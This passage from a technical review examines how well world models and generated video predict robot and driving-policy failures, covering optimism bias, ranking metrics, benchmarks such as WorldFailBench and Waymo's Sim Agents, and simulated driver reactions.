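The ratio is the rate of predicted success for actions that succeed, divided by the same rate for actions that fail. Multiplying the odds of success before seeing a predicted success by this ratio gives the odds afterward. If a coin toss made the predictions, the ratio would be 1. The released model's ratio was 0.88, so its predicted successes were no evidence of success, and a tester who started at 50% should have ended at 47%. After the repair, the same tester should move from 50% to 67%. This is an improvement, but one in three of those predicted successes would still be a failure.

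The released model may have done poorly partly because it received only 16 actions from around the point of change, and a weak grip may have no visible effect until later. But the repaired model received the same 16 actions and did much better.

The repair also increased false alarms. The model rated 38% of successful sequences as failures, compared with 31% after ordinary further training. Most of the increase came from sequences with a tilted wrist, where false alarms rose from 35% to 68%. The model seems partly to have learned that a tilted wrist means failure, although most tilted sequences in the test succeeded. But it also got better at distinguishing success from failure among sequences with the same fault at the same strength. In these comparisons, Xu and colleagues found that a successful sequence received a higher value than a failing one 71% of the time on average, up from 54%,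 where guessing would give 50%.

The figures in the table come from the best of four repaired models. Across all four, the share of failing actions rated as successes ranged from 30% to 43% and averaged 38%. Xu and colleagues had chosen the best one as their main model and report false alarms in detail only for it, so 2.1 is probably an optimistic estimate of the ratio.

The improvement carried over unevenly to other tasks and kinds of fault. Across all faults and strengths, the chance that a successful sequence outscored a failing one rose from 50% to 74% on LIBERO-Goal. In two other groups of tasks, for which the repair had added no altered sequences, it rose from 52% to 63% and from 47% to 59%. In the fourth group it stayed near 50%. When Xu and colleagues left wrist tilt out of the repair and then tested on it, the share of failures rated as successes fell from 83% to 75% in one set of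 demonstrations and rose from 58% to 70% in the other. A developer therefore can't assume that a model repaired for dropped cups will recognise a different accident.

One comparison supports the idea that alternative actions from a shared beginning are especially useful. Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 failures made by altering demonstrations and another on 140 ordinary failures of a policy. Both models had the same number of failures per task and the same successful recordings. The average gap between the values of successful and failing actions was 0.124 for the first model and 0.014 for the second. The two sets of failures also differed in kind and timing, so the shared beginnings may not fully explain the result.

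### The score improves more than the video

All of these figures concern the model's numerical value. A safety tester watching generated video needs accurate images, and the images improved much less. Xu and colleagues compared the predicted image with recorded images from the failed run and the successful original, and counted it as optimistic if it was closer to the success. On 231 of the LIBERO-Goal failures, optimistic values fell from 73% with ordinary further training to 28% with the repair, but optimistic images fell only from 56% to 45%. For wrist tilt, optimistic values fell from 94% to 24% and optimistic images from 100% to 82%. The same model could rate an action as a failure and still generate an image closer to the success.

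They also repaired Ctrl-World, a model whose main output is video. In simulation, optimistic predictions fell from 8 to 6 out of 10, too small a change to rely on. The results were clearer with a real robot arm, which had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. Of 140 altered sequences, 107 failed. After training on successful recordings of the scene, Ctrl-World made 65 of 71 failures look more like successes.

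Xu and colleagues then trained one version on 31 ordinary successful recordings and a second on those plus 90 failures and 24 altered sequences that had succeeded. Across two evaluations with 30 new failures in total, the first version's predictions looked like successes in 27 cases and the second version's in 10. The second version trained on almost five times as many recordings, which could explain some of the improvement. But when they added only the 24 altered successes to the first version's training data, all 15 of its predictions in the first evaluation still looked like successes, so the improvement probably came from the failures.

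The videos fared better with human viewers than in the image comparison. Three volunteers watched clips of 15 failures without knowing which model had produced them. By majority vote, they saw a success in 8 of the earlier model's clips and in none of the repaired model's. When shown clips of five actions that had succeeded, they recognised three successes from the earlier model and all five from the repaired one. This is the most encouraging result on video, though it covers only 15 failures on one cup task with one arm. The cup repair did not help when the same arm had to pick up a cube, although training on cube failures helped slightly.

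### Why a pessimistic model is no better

A model that always shows failure would have no optimism bias, but it would be useless because the outcome it showed would not depend on the action. The results for LIBERO-10, the fourth group of tasks, come close to this. The repaired model rated only 9 of 359 failing sequences as successes, but it also rated only 2 of 331 successful sequences as successes. The released model's results were nearly the same, so the repair did not cause this pessimism.

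Bad labels can also make a model pessimistic. Xu and colleagues trained one model as if every altered sequence had failed, including the 580 that had succeeded. On failures from its own training data, this model appeared less optimistic than the properly repaired one, rating 10% as successes against 17%. This was partly because it gave even successful actions an average value of just 0.15. On new failures, it rated 58% as successes, against 30% for the repaired model. Yang and colleagues assume that every spoiled action fails, so a developer who used their faults to make training data without running them would risk the same mislabelling.

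If a model gives a score, a tester can make the model more pessimistic without any training by raising the threshold for success from 0.5 to 0.9. The test then misses fewer failures but flags more successes as failures, and the ranking of actions stays the same. These false alarms can hide the difference between two policies. If policy A fails in 5% of real runs and policy B in 30%, a model that shows failure in nearly every video makes them look equally bad.

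Cosmos Policy uses the same network for prediction and for choosing actions, so improving its predictions can also make the robot worse at its tasks. After one short repair for simulated kitchen tasks, its success at opening drawers fell from 28 out of 30 attempts to 17. Longer training brought it back to 26, but the gap between the values it assigned to original and altered actions then shrank by half.

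### Teaching a model what cannot happen

Running every altered action takes time, and on a real robot it also means many failed attempts, such as dropped cups. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid these runs. They shift the end point of a recorded arm movement, have their world model generate a video of the result, and check the video for impossible events, such as an object rising with the gripper after a missed grasp. People marked such defects in tens of thousands of videos, and a second model learned to detect them. The researchers then trained the world model further, rewarding it for videos in which the detector found few defects.

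After this training, the share of videos in which human annotators found an implausible interaction fell from 48% to 6% on 160 altered movements. GE-Sim 2.0, which did not receive the training, had 7.5%. But nobody carried out the altered movements in reality, so the annotators could judge only whether the videos were plausible, not whether they were correct. For example, they would have no reason to object to a video in which a cup slips naturally from the gripper, even if a real gripper would have held it.

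Li and colleagues tested correctness separately, in the simulator RoboTwin. Four policies attempted three two-armed tasks in a total of 240 runs, 144 of which failed. DreamTrue and Ctrl-World each generated videos from the first images and the recorded actions. People who did not know which model had made a video judged whether it showed success. The average error in the success rate was 12.9 percentage points for Ctrl-World and 7.1 for DreamTrue. Ctrl-World's videos showed success for 26 of the 144 failed runs, and DreamTrue's for 12.

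The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training against defects, because Ctrl-World and DreamTrue are different models and DreamTrue's training data also included other RoboTwin recordings. The videos were compared with a simulator, whose contact physics may differ from reality. The ratio of correct to false successes, calculated as for Cosmos Policy, is 4.8 for Ctrl-World and 10.6 for DreamTrue. Both are far above the repaired Cosmos Policy's 2.1, but the tests were not equally hard. Ctrl-World and DreamTrue received every action of the run, and the failures they were tested on came from policies that may have missed by a wide margin. The failures in Xu and colleagues' test began as successful demonstrations and went wrong through a single fault.

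DreamTrue showed the wrong outcome in 23 of the 240 runs, made up of the 12 false successes and 11 real successes that it showed as failures. These errors nearly cancelled in the overall success rate, which was off by only 0.4 points. They cancelled less within groups of ten runs that shared a policy, task and visual setting, which explains the 7.1 points. The videos would therefore give a developer almost the right overall rate, but about one in ten showed the wrong ending, and the cancellation doesn't help an investigator who wants to know how a particular run would have ended.

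## Can generated video tell which robot policy is safer, and how safe it is?

A developer choosing between two robot policies can tolerate some videos with the wrong ending, as long as the errors don't favour one policy over the other. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team tested whether this holds for eight policies, using generated video and more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The policies were versions of one model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a two-armed robot.

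### Eight policies inside Veo

The world model is Veo 2, a text-to-video model, trained further on recordings of robots doing many kinds of task. It takes the current camera image and a list of future robot poses, and generates the images that should follow. Because one camera can easily lose sight of an object, the model generates four views tiled into a single picture, with one from above, one from the side and one from each wrist. Each test is a closed-loop run of eight seconds, in which the policy plans up to a second of movement at a time. People then watch the video and mark it as a success or a failure.

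The first comparison used five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, in scenes similar to the training data. The team varied the positions of the objects and the wording of the instruction, which might contain typing errors or be in another language. Across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the videos ranked the eight policies accurately. The predicted success rates rose roughly in line with the real ones but were too low.

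For the second comparison, the team used an image editor to change the scenes as viewed from above, and another version of Veo 2 generated matching images for the other three views. The edits put a coloured cloth behind the objects, added a small or a large soft toy as a distraction, or introduced an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. The team then rebuilt these scenes with real objects and ran five of the policies in them. For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the videos predicted that the toys would reduce performance least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar objects most, which broadly matched the real trials. With unfamiliar objects, all the policies did badly, so they were hard to tell apart.

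The videos also suggested that many of these failures occurred because the policy favored objects from its training data. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it reached for a familiar banana instead.

### Two measures of agreement

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. If R_i is the real success rate of policy i, P_i the predicted one, and a bar marks the average over all policies, it is

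r = Σ(R_i − R̄)(P_i − P̄) / √(Σ(R_i − R̄)² · Σ(P_i − P̄)²).

It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line.

The other measure, mean maximum rank violation or MMRV, concerns the order of the policies. It comes from *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), a study of physics-based simulators. For each policy, it finds the worst mistake in the predicted order, measured by the real difference between the two policies, and averages these mistakes:

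MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| · 1[(P_i < P_j) ≠ (R_i < R_j)].

The bracket is 1 if the videos put policies i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of real trials, and the videos swap the first two. The three policies contribute 0.20, 0.20 and 0, which average to an MMRV of 0.13. If the first two had succeeded in 80% and 78% of real trials, the same swap would give an MMRV of only 0.013. An ordinary rank correlation penalizes both mistakes equally, as *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out.

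For the best policy across the four kinds of scene change, the Gemini Robotics team reports a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. Because the MMRV is above zero, the ranking from the videos must have at least one pair of conditions reversed or tied. These figures also rest on only four conditions. *H2RBench* (2026), which compares four methods per task, pools its results across tasks because rank statistics on four methods are unstable. A random guess would order three policies correctly one time in six, but eight policies only once in 40,320, so the eight-policy comparison is more convincing.

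The real success rates are also estimates. If each policy had one real trial per combination, 80 in total, the measured rate for a policy that succeeds half the time would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Neither the real trials nor the videos could then reliably rank two policies that differ by five points.

### A perfect correlation and the wrong failure rate

Both measures can be perfect while every success rate is wrong:

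| Policy | Real success | Generated success | Real failure | Generated failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | 20% | 5% |
| B | 60% | 85% | 40% | 15% |
| C | 40% | 75% | 60% | 25% |

The generated success rate is always half the real rate plus 55 percentage points, so the data lie on a straight line, the correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0. A developer can safely conclude from the videos that A succeeds most often. But A fails in 20% of real trials and only 5% of generated ones. If the rule is to release no policy that fails more than 10% of the time, A would wrongly pass based on the videos. The videos also misstate the relative risk, since C fails three times as often as A in real trials but five times as often in generated ones.

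*GigaWorld-1* (2026), a guide to building world models for testing robots, uses correlation with real success rates as its main measure. That suits a developer who only wants to pick the best of several policies. A developer who wants to claim how often a policy fails needs other figures, such as the mean bias error in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots. This is the average of generated minus real success rates, which is 25 points in the example. Because errors in opposite directions cancel out in this average, the developer also needs the average size of the errors.

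A test on real robots shows how much ranking can differ from measuring. In *PiL-World*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) ran one policy on a real two-armed robot and then, from the same starting images, ran it in closed loop inside two world models. These were Ctrl-World and their own model, PiL-World, whose training included failed attempts. Three people judged every run.

| Task | Real success | In PiL-World | In Ctrl-World |
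|---|---|---|---|
| Sort cubes by size | 83.3% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
| Stack bowls | 96.7% | 92.5% | 24.1% |
| Stack blocks | 50.0% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

PiL-World's rates differed from the real ones by 12 points on average, and Ctrl-World's by 63. Ctrl-World's rates still ranked the three tasks correctly and had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates, compared with 0.99 for PiL-World.

These two correlations involve only one policy, so they show that both models can distinguish a hard task from an easy one. Ma and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 for PiL-World across several saved versions of the policy, but they pooled the three tasks, so much of that agreement could come from blocks being harder to stack than bowls. Testing whether the model can compare policies would require calculating the correlation within each task.

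A small error in the success rate can also be large relative to the failure rate. On the bowls, PiL-World was off by only 4.2 points, but it showed failure in 7.5% of runs, compared with 3.3% in reality. On the blocks, an obvious visual error, such as an object vanishing, appeared on average 43% of the way through the video, so the judges often had to decide the outcome from footage that already contained errors. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the model's weakness with contact, the small number of tasks and the reliance on human judges.

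A developer also can't reuse a correction from someone else's test, because the error can go in either direction. Ctrl-World's estimates were far too pessimistic here. In the simulator tests by Li and colleagues, the baseline for DreamTrue gave estimates that were too optimistic, mostly where policies rarely succeeded.

The best agreement so far also comes from replaying actions. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six policies in 90 sessions each and reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002, with GPT-5 as judge. But the world model received each policy's action sequence, so the policies never had to react to generated images. Actions from a real run can also reveal the outcome, since a robot that misses a cup usually goes back for it. The result is useful for checking a world model against existing recordings, but it is weaker evidence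 about tests in which the policy has to respond to a scene that never existed.

### Failing for the wrong reason

Even with a correct failure rate, a developer would not know what to repair or how dangerous the failures are. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether policies fail in the same way in generated video as in the reference environment. It ran seven world models in closed loop and compared them with two physics simulators and a real humanoid robot, the G1. Experts labelled each failure as a planning error, such as choosing the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the right one, and noted the stage at which the task went wrong.

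The largest comparison used five policies on 20 two-armed tasks in the simulator RoboTwin, with 50 runs for each policy and task. The researchers repeated the simulator runs to see how well the simulator agreed with itself. The table shows the correlations across policies, calculated within each task and then averaged:

| What is compared | Simulator repeated | DW05, the best model on success rates | The other six models |
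|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.942 | 0.597 | −0.307 to 0.260 |
| Planning failures | 0.796 | 0.456 | −0.121 to 0.353 |
| Execution failures | 0.831 | 0.348 | −0.306 to 0.204 |
| Stage of failure | 0.903 | 0.052 | −0.123 to 0.095 |

DW05 does worse on both types of failure than on success rates. Part of that drop is expected, because simulator results also agree less with each other on types of failure. As a share of the simulator's own figure, DW05's falls only from 63% for success to 57% for planning failures, and then to 42% for execution failures. DW05 also has almost no ability to tell which policies fail at which stage, and the simulator's level of agreement does not explain that result.

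The frequency of each type of failure in the models also differed from that in the simulator by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points between two sets of simulator runs. In a task where the robot had to arrange blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of simulator runs and failed at placing in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, it failed to grasp the smallest block in 6% of runs and failed at placing in 46%. A developer relying on DreamDojo would therefore try to improve placing, even though grasping was the more common failure in the simulator.

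These correlations are much weaker than the agreement reported for Veo, but the tests differ. The Gemini Robotics team calculated one success rate per policy over all five tasks, while Zhang and colleagues compared policies within each task, where a few unusual runs matter more. Three of the five policies Zhang and colleagues tested were also the same model trained on different amounts of data. But the repeated simulator runs show that the differences between the policies were real and that a good enough world model could have detected them. Veo 2 was not among the seven models tested, so its performance on this test is unknown.

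On the real G1 robot, errors in the frequency of failure types ranged from 9 to 24 points. How well policies could be compared depended heavily on the task. A2World's correlation on failure types was 0.51 for sweeping up rubbish and −0.21 for collecting clothes. Neither correlation is precise, because each task had only four versions of the policy.

### When a small change makes a policy fail

Zhang and colleagues also searched RoboTwin for scenes where a slight change in an object's position, angle or size altered a policy's success rate by at least 30 percentage points. They settled on 60 such pairs of scenes, remeasured the real changes in success rate with new runs, and then had each world model run both scenes in each pair ten times.

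In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. Over all pairs, predictions of how much the success rate would change were off by an average of 46 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model and what was altered. DW05, the best model for comparing policies' success rates, predicted the direction of the change correctly in only 56% of cases for position, 31% for angle and 29% for size.

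The models understated the change in 95% of the comparisons, partly because the researchers had picked scenes with large changes, and no model can overstate a fall from 100% to 0%. The errors in direction are harder to explain by the choice of scenes. Because of these errors, a developer who used the models to look for a robot's weak spots could mistake the dangerous position of the bottle for the safe one.

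Few other benchmarks test anything similar. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, catalogued 160 benchmarks for robots and world models and found counterfactual ability "almost entirely unmeasured". In that catalogue, 113 benchmarks run a policy and count successes, 43 score predictions without acting on them, and only four turn a model's prediction into actions and score the result. In a closer look at particular abilities, the survey lists six benchmarks under counterfactual and physical inference, but some of those only test predictions of what will happen next. WorldFailBench, which appeared a month later, uses pairs of scenes to test interventions rather than counterfactuals in Pearl's sense.

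### A successful task can be dangerous

All the rankings so far are by success, which is different from safety, so the Gemini Robotics team also searched directly for dangerous behaviour. They generated requests with matching pictures of a table, then used a language model to keep only those that contained a hazard and required both the words and the picture to resolve. For example, "Pick up the bottle" would qualify if one of several bottles was dangerous. A request to pour bleach on an electronic device would not, because a filter could reject it without running the policy.

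In one video, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper on the way. In another, a robot told to close a laptop with a pair of scissors lying on it closed the lid on the scissors. When the team set up both scenes with real props, the policy did the same things.

The laptop example shows why a success rate can't stand in for a safety measure. The lid was shut, so a judge who only checks whether the robot completed the task would record a success. A policy that stopped because of the scissors would be marked a failure and rank lower for being more careful. To rank policies by safety, the team would have had to run several of them through the same dangerous scenes, in video and in reality, and compare how often each did harm. The paper's examples all come from one policy, so they are good evidence that two hazards exist but don't show which policy is safer.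 The paper also doesn't report how many predicted dangers failed to appear in reality.

The team reports that contact is hard to simulate, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appears while the gripper is handling another. Runs also last only eight seconds, too short to show a pan burning if it is left on a hot stove. Tests with props aren't fully realistic either, so the team suggests combining many generated tests with a few careful real ones.

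### What a failure and a pass are worth

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 edited scenes, and the policy would really do something dangerous in 100 of them. The world model shows the danger in 40 of those 100 and shows a false danger in 45 of the other 900.

| | Really dangerous | Really harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video shows danger | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Video shows no danger | 60 | 855 | 915 |

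The developer can stage the 85 scenes with props and will find 40 real hazards. Staging 85 randomly chosen scenes would find about eight or nine. Failures in the video are therefore valuable leads, even though more than half are false, because a real test can check each one.

A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. It lowers the chance that a scene is dangerous only from 10% to 6.6%, and the 915 scenes that passed give the developer no particular event to stage. If the world model showed 90 of the 100 dangers instead of 40, a pass would lower the chance to 1.2%, which would be reassuring. But to know that a model catches 90% of dangers, the developer would have to stage some of the scenes that passed or test the model on failures already known from reality. Reproducing the failures that a video shows, as the Gemini Robotics team did, doesn't show how many the model missed.

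A model that shows too few successes overall, as Veo and PiL-World both did, can still miss particular failures. If 20 of 100 real runs fail, and the videos show 30 failures of which only 10 match real ones, then the videos show half of the real failures as successes. The Gemini Robotics team compares success rates but does not report how often the video and the real run had the same outcome in the same scene, so a success in its videos could be more or less reliable than the rates suggest.

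A video model that shows failure in almost every run also gives developers no useful leads. In a task from LIBERO, the other simulator in WorldFailBench, three policies failed to grasp a tin of soup in 18 to 36% of runs. In video generated by DreamDojo, they failed in 98 to 100%. A developer who followed up every generated failure would have to repeat nearly the whole test in reality.

Generating more videos does not make up for failures that the video model doesn't show. If 300 independent generated runs contain no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate in generated video is below about 1%. If the model shows only 40% of real failures, the same runs are compatible with a real failure rate of up to 2.5%. If nobody has measured the share of real failures that the model shows, the runs put no upper limit on the real rate.

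## Do generated people and drivers react as real ones would?

The truck driver on the ramp is watching the taxi and can react to it, unlike a cup that a gripper is approaching. If the taxi keeps its speed, he may brake, hold his own speed or accelerate. His choice depends on his intention, which no camera shows, and on what he expects the taxi to do. Other drivers then react to him. Several of these reactions are reasonable, so a generated video that differs from the real outcome isn't necessarily wrong.

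Physics-IQ could stage each of its scenes twice to see how much a repeat varies, but no one can rerun a moment with the same person, who will remember the first time. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) used data from a Canadian driving simulator in which another car turned into the participant's path. Each of the 52 participants faced three such conflicts, but the paper kept only the first, because response times and collision rates changed significantly afterwards, which suggests that the drivers had begun to expect trouble.

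A tester can still put many people in the same situation once each, and compare the distribution of their reactions with the distribution in many generated videos. Suppose that when the taxi goes first, 70 of 100 real truck drivers brake, 25 hold their speed and 5 accelerate, while the generated drivers split 80, 20 and 0. One common measure of the difference is the total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σ_r |p(r) − q(r)|,

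where p(r) and q(r) are the real and generated shares of reaction r. Here it is 10%, which looks good. But the generator has left out the drivers who accelerate, and they may cause most of the crashes. A small sample of real people can hide them too. With 22 drivers, there is about a one in three chance of seeing no example of a reaction that 5% of drivers have.

### How close to the recording?

Road recordings show each situation only once, so they don't provide a distribution of outcomes to compare a simulator's with. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, a public contest for simulated road users, therefore measures how probable the one recorded future is according to the simulator. An entrant receives a map and one second of everyone's movements, and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds as moving boxes, without video. The score combines the likelihoods of features such as speed, acceleration,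 distance to the nearest object, collisions and running red lights.

The top entries have almost the same score. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists the model SMART-R1 at 0.7855 and a simulation in which everyone keeps a constant velocity at 0.3985. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists TrajTok, the 2025 winner, at 0.7852. Waymo is holding no formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page.

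Cornelisse tested the score itself in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. On recordings without collisions or off-road driving, 32 exact copies of the real future scored 0.820, so that is roughly the highest possible score. But in 5,000 scenes from Waymo's data, 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% left the road, mostly because of labelling errors. A copy of the real driving with these events removed scored only 0.72. A difference of 0.0003 between two entries is therefore no evidence that one has more humanlike drivers. The score also doesn't account for timing, so a truck that brakes too late can score as well on speed and acceleration as one that brakes in time.

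The way the score handles rare events is a problem for anyone estimating a failure rate. As Cornelisse describes the calculation, it averages likelihoods. For a yes-or-no feature such as a collision, the likelihood is roughly the share of the 32 futures that match the recording. Suppose 5% of scenes of some kind really end in a collision. A simulator that also has collisions in 5% of its futures gets an average of

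0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905,

while one that never has a collision gets 0.95. The simulator with the wrong rate wins. Averaging the logarithms of the likelihoods would have favoured the correct rate.

### When the car leaves the recording

In Waymo's contest, the entrant also simulates the self-driving car, so the score doesn't test how other road users respond when the car does something unexpected. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) test this in *ReactSim-Bench*. They used a planning model to generate new paths for the car in 2,636 recorded scenes, then checked by hand that the other drivers could reasonably avoid a collision. If those drivers repeat their recorded movements, 83% of the scenes contain a collision.

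The table counts the vehicles per scene that hit the test car and were at fault:

| Simulator | Average distance from the recorded paths | Collisions when it drives every car | Collisions when the test car takes its own path |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |
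| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 |

TrajTok's collisions rise from one in a hundred scenes to one in seven when the test car follows a fixed path instead of being driven by the simulator. Some increase was inevitable, because the test car never gives way and the simulator can no longer steer all the cars around each other. MTR's vehicles stray three times as far from the recordings as CATK's but cause hardly any more collisions, so closeness to the recording is a poor guide to how well simulated drivers react.

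Zhang and colleagues treat fewer collisions as better, which makes sense if the simulated drivers are hitting a car that any real driver would have avoided. But nobody has put real drivers in these scenes, so we don't know how many collisions a realistic simulator should produce. A simulator whose drivers were more alert than any human would do best on this test, and would make a reckless driving policy look safe.

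The choice of simulated drivers can also change which policy looks better. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Hagedorn and colleagues, who replaced a rule-based driver model with a learned one. The planners' scores fell by different amounts, and their ranking changed.

### Reactions in the video itself

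These simulators move boxes, so a video generator would still have to draw the scene. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two steps. One part of the model estimates the future positions and speeds of the other road users from recent frames and the car's planned path. Another part generates a video that fits the estimate.

Recordings show only how people reacted to the path the car actually took. For those paths, ReactDrive's average error in the other road users' positions was about 10% lower than Cosmos 3's on Waymo's data. For altered paths, Wang and colleagues asked people which of two videos showed the more plausible reactions, and they chose ReactDrive's in 96.0% of 623 comparisons with five other models. They also preferred its picture quality in 91.8% of comparisons, so clearer images may explain part of the result. Viewers can judge whether a truck brakes naturally,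 but one video can't show how many drivers would have braked.

ReactDrive cannot supply that distribution either, because it makes a single estimate of the others' movements for each history and planned path. A new seed changes the video but not the estimate. The estimate can also be confounded, as in the parked-van example. If taxis mostly kept their speed when the truck was already hanging back, going first will look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues cite ReactDrive's low rate of apparent collisions on altered paths (0.26%, against 0.47% for Cosmos 3) as evidence in its favour, but a model whose truck drivers always gave way would also have a low rate.

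### Removing a car from a junction

*TrafficImag* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes footage from a fixed camera above a junction, removes or adds a road user, and generates the next eight seconds of video. If the tester removes a car that another driver was waiting for, that driver should set off sooner.

Three people judge each clip without knowing which model made it, and a clip succeeds only if it meets four conditions. The starting scene must contain the requested change, and a removed car must not reappear. The controlled vehicle must follow a legal route to the correct exit. Vehicles whose routes cross must pass in the correct order without driving through each other. Everything unrelated to the change must stay as it was.

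Three generators each produced three clips for each of 20 scenarios. The share of successful clips was 55.0% for Seedance 2.0, 43.3% for Sora 2 Pro and 35.0% for Veo 3.1. Seedance's vehicles sometimes changed identity or left their route near the end, Sora's often failed to complete the manoeuvre, and Veo more often added traffic or altered vehicles that should have stayed the same.

Seedance did much worse with less detailed instructions:

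| What Seedance 2.0 receives | Vehicles interact correctly | All four conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| A text prompt | 38.3% | 23.3% |
| Also an edited first frame | 40.0% | 31.7% |
| Also a script of what each affected vehicle does | 55.0% | 40.0% |
| Also marks showing which vehicle is which | 61.7% | 46.7% |
| Also legal routes and a list of what must not change | 71.7% | 55.0% |

Interaction improved most with the script, which specifies who waits and who goes first. The final score therefore measures how well the generator carries out a reaction already set by the script. If the script has the truck driver waiting for the taxi, a perfect clip shows him waiting, whether or not real drivers would. Even when people had corrected the script and the first frame, 23.3% of clips failed.

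Li and colleagues also generated 45 pairs of clips, one with the change and one without. In 36 pairs, both clips met all four conditions, and in 30 of those the affected driver responded in the specified direction. When the change was a removal, drivers entered the junction a median of 0.9 seconds earlier. The 80% pass rate for pairs is oddly high, given that only 55% of the best generator's single clips passed, but the pairs came from a different set of 15 scenarios, which may have been easier.

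The footage comes from only two sites, and the benchmark represents roads as areas of the image, with no measurements in metres. It can show that one car went before another, but not how fast they were going or how much room they had, so Li and colleagues say it can't certify collision risk.

### The driver who stops yielding

*CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a recorded scene that ended safely and looks for the road user whose caution kept it safe, such as a truck driver who waited. It keeps everyone in the scene but changes that person's behaviour. The system works with paths on a map seen from above, not with video.

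For two vehicles whose routes cross, it calculates a danger score,

s = v_rel / (Δt + 0.5),

where v_rel is their relative speed and Δt the time between their arrivals at the crossing point. At 10 metres per second, a truck that arrives two seconds after the taxi scores 4, and one that arrives half a second after it scores 10. For a vehicle following another, the score is the closing speed divided by the smallest distance between them. The system generally picks the road user with the highest score, giving priority to crossing routes. It does not rerun the scene with each driver changed to see whose caution really mattered.

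A diffusion model then generates new paths for everybody by removing noise, much as a video generator does with images. As it does so, the system pulls the chosen driver's path towards the crossing point and shrinks the difference in arrival times towards zero. The tester dictates what the chosen driver does, so nobody has to guess his intention, but the model still has to predict how everyone else will respond, based on what it has learned.

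In 100 recorded scenes, 22.7% of the longest rollouts (8 to 10 seconds) ended in a collision between the chosen driver and the test car, compared with at most 15.3% for five earlier methods. Jing and colleagues measure realism by the average distance between the new paths and the recorded ones (1.88 metres) and by the share of new paths that leave the road (1.9%). A short distance means the change was small, but it doesn't show that a real driver would have made it, since the recorded driver waited.

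The 22.7% is not an estimate of how often such crashes happen, partly because Jing and colleagues generate 16 rollouts per scene and keep the most dangerous. If each rollout independently had a 1.6% chance of a collision, 22.7% of scenes would have at least one collision among their 16 rollouts. Even 1.6% would be too high for ordinary traffic, because the system steers the driver into the conflict. The method can find hazards, but estimating a failure rate would require counting how often real truck drivers in that position pull out.

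### Modelling surprise

Footage contains few emergencies, so models trained on it have little basis for predicting what people do in one. Schumann and colleagues, four of whom work at Waymo and three at Delft University of Technology, model the driver's thinking instead. They use active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to minimise surprise.

The simulated driver estimates the other car's position and speed from how large the car looks and how quickly that size grows, rather than from exact values. It can't detect growth below a certain threshold. It then predicts many possible futures for the other car, favouring those that obey traffic norms. If these futures fit its current plan badly, surprise accumulates, and when the total reaches a limit it searches for a new plan. It considers only a limited number of plans, as a person under pressure would. In one run, a car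 ahead braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to detect this, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 to move from one pedal to the other, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

In a study at the University of Leeds, an oncoming car swerved into the participant's lane at one of three angles, with 21 or 22 drivers per angle. When the car cut across steeply, most drivers steered towards the opposite lane, and when it came only partly into their lane, most steered towards the shoulder. At the middle angle most of them crashed, probably because they couldn't tell where the car was going. The model's simulated driver showed the same pattern and crashed in 82.3% of runs at the middle angle. When it could consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in only 51.6%, so a simulator whose driver plans too well would miss much of the danger.

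At the shallow angle, however, the simulated driver typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Schumann and colleagues had also adjusted the model by hand to fit the Leeds data and a set of rear-end conflicts, although they then tested it on the Canadian study with the same settings. For the merge, the main limitation is that the simulated driver assumes the other vehicle won't react to it, whereas a truck driver may pull out because he expects the taxi to brake.

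A model like this could control the truck's movement in a simulator while a generator supplies the images. Its reactions vary from run to run, so it produces a distribution of them, and a tester can change how much the simulated driver notices. Waymo (2026) instead uses the model, which it calls the Reference Driver, to check whether its robotaxis avoid crashes as well as a careful, competent person would. That standard is sensible for the robotaxi, but if every simulated truck driver were careful and competent, the test would leave out distracted drivers, such as those looking at their phones.

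### People near robots

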